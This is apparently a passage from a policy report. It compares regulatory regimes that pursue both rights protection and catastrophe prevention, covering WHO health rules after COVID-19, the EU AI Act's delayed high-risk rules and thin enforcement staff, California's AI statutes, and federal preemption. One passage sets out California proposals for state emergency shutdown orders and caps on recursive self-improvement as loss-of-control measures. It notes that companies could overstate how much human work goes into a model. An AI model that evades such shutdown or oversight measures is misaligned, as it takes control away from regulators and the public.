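COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in both halves of the regime. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority and had to ask China for details. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. The reprimand violated his rights and also made the catastrophe harder to detect.

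The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the WHO could have declared it at least a week earlier. The panel was more critical of governments, many of which did little in February despite the declaration. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. No treaty could have prevented all of them, and national governments' decisions mattered far more than the date of the declaration.

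Many governments also closed their borders against the WHO's advice, often without sending it the required explanation. These closures weakened the incentive to report outbreaks, because a country that reported one could face travel bans. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

But the WHO's advice was not always right. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few deaths in the first two years. It then rationed quarantine places by lottery, which left many citizens stranded abroad. In 2022 the High Court accepted the need for quarantine but ruled that the lottery had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to come home. The health regulations gave those citizens no way to complain, so they had to rely on national law.

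The regulations fail the test on rights. Governments report every year on capacities such as laboratories and disease surveillance, but they don't receive a comparable score for respecting human rights. The independent panel found that even the preparedness scores had not predicted which countries would cope best, partly because the scores didn't account for political leadership and public trust.

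Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and most have applied the changes since September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to help countries carry out their duties. They also add equity and solidarity to the treaty's principles. The committee can't punish anyone, and the amendments still give individuals no right to complain. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

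### One authority or two?

| Regime | Who runs it | Rule for conflicts | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch plant safety | One permitting authority, with one risk calculation | Individual limit binds; officials must justify exceeding the group benchmark | Group risk |
| US Clean Air Act | One agency, with separate data on accidents and emissions | None | Accident prevention |
| Australian finance | Two regulators that share information | None | Customer protection |
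| US finance | A council and a bureau whose director sits on it | Council can cancel a bureau rule | Customer protection |
| Health regulations | The WHO, which relies on governments to comply | Least restrictive measure that works | Individual rights |

Neither a single authority nor two separate ones is clearly better. A single authority can use the same inspectors and data for both aims, as the Dutch rules show, but a hostile government can weaken both aims at once. Having two authorities makes it harder for one aim to absorb the other, but this separation did not help Australian bank customers, whose regulator was independent but too lenient.

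There are too few regimes to separate the effect of a design from other differences between countries. The contrast between Australia and the Netherlands is a reason not to give the design much credit. In industry, better equipment, insurers and the fear of lawsuits may have prevented as many accidents as the rules did. Combining the aims is still possible, since the Clean Air Act has pursued both for more than 35 years without either displacing the other.

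Using shared data seems easier to copy than the other parts of these designs. Dutch officials calculate both kinds of risk from the same facts about a plant, so they can see when a site is safe for each neighbour but too dangerous for the town. A rule for resolving conflicts between the two aims is also useful, but it needs to work in both directions. The American council can overrule the consumer bureau to protect stability, but nobody has a matching power to overrule the council on behalf of customers.

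The weaker half also needs its own public record of harm. If ASIC had published a yearly count of customers banks had wrongly charged, Carmichael would have found it much harder to write that Australia had seen remarkably few frauds.

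## Do AI laws already combine both framings, and which half is enforced?

The EU AI Act combines both framings, but the two halves are now on different timetables. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, were due to start the same day, but an amending regulation had postponed them less than a week earlier. California also pursues both aims, through many separate statutes, and its rights-based statutes have more enforcers.

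### How the EU's two halves came apart

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. It wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The legislators preferred fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament voted for the final text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). National governments agreed on 29 June, and the regulation took effect on 27 July.

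Some of the rights-based rules did start on time. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that enforcement of the bans began on 2 August, along with new rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and companies to label deepfakes. An authority can therefore already fine an employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions, but not yet a supplier that never tested its hiring software for bias.

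The official reasons for the delay were that standards were late and authorities weren't ready. But missing standards only partly explain it, because the rules for general-purpose models took effect without any. According to the European Parliament's timeline, by October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for these models. It relied on the Code of Practice instead, although following the Code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

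The model rules were easier to start. They apply to a few dozen providers, most of them with large legal departments, and a single regulator in Brussels oversees them. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of companies and public bodies and depend on authorities in 27 countries. A small firm that sells hiring software also needs a standard much more than OpenAI does, because without one it would have to work out what counts as adequate testing.

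Industry pressure also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the model rules and the high-risk rules. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules only. The model rules had formally applied since August, so delaying them would have meant suspending duties that companies already had.

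The delay pleased neither side. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had already warned in its *Open Letter* (2025), written on behalf of 31 organisations, that the planned amendments threatened to "deregulate and delay" the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Both critics agree that the delay doesn't solve the problem that caused it. Most standards are still missing, so companies may well ask for another extension in 2027.

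The amendment also loosened some duties. Companies and public bodies that use AI must now take measures to help their staff learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A provider that declares its listed system harmless must still register it in the EU database, but no longer has to include a summary of its reasons. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and rights groups have lost an easy way to spot dubious exemptions.

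The amendment also strengthened the rights half by banning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal had not included this ban. Legislators added it after users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people in early 2026. The ban took effect a year before the rules on biased hiring software are due to start.

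### Who is there to enforce the Act?

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. Roughly the same number of providers have since received formal requests for information from the office. The AI Office as a whole had more than 125 staff in 2025 and can consult a panel of 60 independent scientists.

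Eight AI safety think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the 36 posts to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. The article predicts that such a small team will mostly act on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. The amended Act requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget negotiations.

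So far the office has acted quickly, but mostly by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. The office does not appear to have fined a model provider yet. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

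National enforcement is much further behind. Every member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate two kinds of authority: a market surveillance authority, which investigates companies, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside certifiers. The available counts differ:

| Source | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's research service | March 2026 | 8 of 27 countries had a listed contact point |
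| European Commission's list | Continuously updated | 8 contact points, 3 of them awaiting final adoption |
| Future of Life Institute | 17 June 2026 | 9 countries had both authorities, 12 had made partial progress and 6 had neither |

The first figure comes from the Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) and the second from the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The third comes from the Future of Life Institute and is probably the most useful, because the Institute checks national laws. It counts Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta as having both authorities, though none of them is on the Commission's list. Germany and France were still only partly ready in June. Even the count of nine may overstate readiness, since a government can designate an authority without giving it inspectors. In August the Commission was still reminding governments that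 enforcement depends on authorities having enough resources.

All 27 countries had, however, named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and data protection authorities. But under the 2026 amendment, these bodies must request companies' documents through the market surveillance authority. Belgium had not appointed a market surveillance authority by June, so an equality commission there would have had no way to request documents under the amendment. It could still use any powers it has under other laws.

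The amendment also moves some rights cases to Brussels by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring program based on one of its models, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would supervise the employers using the program. In the cases it handles, the office can fine a company for breaching any duty under the Act, which closes part of the gap in penalties for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment. If a national authority suspects one of these companies of breaking the law, it can ask the office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

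This arrangement gives some victims a better-equipped regulator than their own country provides. But one office will have to choose between investigating a biased hiring program and investigating a model that might help someone make a nerve agent. The twin peaks model in finance tries to avoid this kind of conflict by separating the two jobs. The detailed procedures for cases about AI systems were still in draft in November 2026.

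### California's many statutes

California regulates AI through several laws rather than a single one like the EU's. The state's Civil Rights Department enforces the rules against discrimination in automated hiring. A separate privacy agency enforces the rules on automated decisions, and other statutes cover companion chatbots, deepfakes and the government's use of AI. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks.

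The rights half is easier for individuals to use. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the Civil Rights Department and later sue the employer, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

But the rights-based rules are also piecemeal. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decisions and have a human review some decisions to discipline or fire them. He called the bill too broad, which had also been one of his objections to SB 1047.

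After the summer's incidents, Newsom became more willing to regulate frontier models. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement mixes new laws with proposals, which are easy to confuse.

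| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports (SB 53) | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| A framework for organisations that independently verify AI systems (SB 813) | Signed into law; Newsom has told agencies to speed up the work |
| A state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence (AB 1405) | Signed into law; Newsom has told agencies to speed up the work |
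| Baseline safety standards set by the state | Proposal |
| Compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment | Proposal |
| State power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Proposal |
| State power to cap recursive self-improvement | Proposal |

Recursive self-improvement here means that an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap on it would require measuring how much of the work the model does, and companies have an obvious reason to overstate their researchers' involvement. Shutdown orders are simpler in principle, but the state would have to learn about an emergency in time, so the recommendations would also expand incident reporting.

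The proposals would reverse SB 53's central choice to let developers write their own standards. They could also close the gap for well-funded start-ups with little revenue, since the baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. The shutdown power and the cap address catastrophe and loss of control. The auditor registry could combine both framings, because AB 1405 covers audits of compliance with state law generally, which could include discrimination law.

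None of the proposals is binding until the legislature acts. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

### Could a federal law remove state protections?

Congress could override much of this state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last phrase would have covered Colorado's law on decisions about loans, jobs and housing. The bill exempted requirements under a "generally applicable law" that treated AI like comparable technology, so ordinary discrimination law would probably have survived, but duties written specifically for AI, such as telling applicants about hiring software, would not have. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

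President Trump tried another way to limit state AI laws in December 2025, with an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could also lose some broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order can directly affect one only through judges, federal agencies or Congress.

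The order criticizes one kind of rights-based law. It says Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also calls for a proposed federal statute that would override conflicting state AI laws. The proposal should exempt state laws on certain subjects, including "child safety protections" and state governments' own use of AI. Discrimination is not on the list of exemptions, though officials may add other subjects.

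The order could also affect catastrophe-based laws. It singles out state laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosures.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 is instead meant to prevent catastrophes. Politico published the confidential draft in October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that this provision's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

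A loosely worded federal law about AI catastrophes could accidentally override state protections against discrimination. American courts have sometimes read override clauses very broadly. A 1978 federal statute barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the statute stopped states from using their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. If a federal AI law overrode every state law "relating to" the safety or testing of frontier models, a supplier whose hiring program ran on such a model could argue that the law also overrode a state's rule on bias testing.

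SB 53 offers a much safer model for federal preemption. It overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 only if they specifically regulate frontier developers "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk". A federal law with the same limit would displace much of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but leave Illinois's rules on AI in employment alone. Congress could also add a sentence expressly preserving state civil rights, employment and consumer law, which would make the supplier's argument very hard to win.

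There is a good case for one federal standard on catastrophic risk. Pathogens and cyberattacks can cross state borders, and the different audit rules in three states already create extra work without necessarily making models safer. The case is much weaker for discrimination, because states have enforced their own employment laws alongside federal law for decades. State law also matters more now that federal agencies give low priority to unintended discrimination.

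Democrats will control the next Congress, which makes a sweeping override of state AI laws less likely. But Congress could still compromise by passing new safety rules for frontier models and giving companies a broad override in return. State protections against discrimination would be most at risk in such a deal, since many of its supporters would be thinking mainly about catastrophes.

### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

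Some critics think that talk of catastrophe already does this damage, even without an override clause. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. These critics worry that warnings about extinction make biased software and wrongful benefit decisions seem trivial, and help companies by shifting regulators' attention to a hypothetical future.

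Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

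The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. However, participants read only a few headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of similar coverage would do.

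They also can't tell us much about governments. A person can worry more about bioweapons without worrying less about discrimination, but a committee with time for ten hearings can add one on bioweapons only by dropping one on another subject. Regulators face the same limit. If ten of the AI Office's 36 evaluators spend a month testing one model's knowledge of chemistry, they can't spend that month testing another model for bias. Public alarm could also lead a parliament to fund more hearings and evaluators. Whether government attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to other harms therefore depends on whether the total budget grows.

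In the EU, the half that deals with catastrophes is now in force while much of the rights half is not, but the first doesn't seem to have crowded out the second. The standards were late long before the Hugging Face break-in, and companies had asked to postpone the model rules too. Most of the missing enforcers are national officials, whom the Commission did not move to the AI Office. Legislators also added a ban that protects people from a present harm.

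California's record is just as ambiguous. Newsom signed a catastrophe law and vetoed a workers' rights bill within two weeks, but he had vetoed a stronger catastrophe bill a year earlier for similar reasons. His preference for light regulation explains all three decisions at least as well as a preference for preventing one kind of harm. His later proposals focus on frontier models, though they followed a series of incidents involving those models.

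A better test would track legislators' hearing time and regulators' staff and budgets over several years to see whether work on discrimination shrank when work on catastrophe grew. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. Until someone does, the survey experiments shouldn't reassure rights groups much, but the EU's delay isn't good evidence for their fear either.

### Where rights groups and safety groups agree

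The two movements still have different priorities. EDRi and its allies wanted the high-risk rules to start on time and national authorities to be ready for them. The safety think tanks want more people who can evaluate frontier models. In the United States, civil rights organisations worry that federal rules for frontier models will become an excuse to cancel state rules on automated decisions, while safety groups worry that those federal rules will be too weak to stop a dangerous release.

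Supporters of rights-based and catastrophe-based regulation have most in common when somebody proposes to remove both kinds of law. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, opposed the ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025, and so did the Future of Life Institute and the youth-led safety group Encode. Their motives differed, but the ban would have blocked state rules on both hiring software and frontier models.

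In Europe, advocates of both framings share an interest in enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asks for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information. This would help both a researcher who found a dangerous model and a job applicant or trade union with evidence of biased hiring software.

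Funding is harder to agree on. The 160 posts the think tanks propose would all be in Brussels and would not give Belgium a market surveillance authority.
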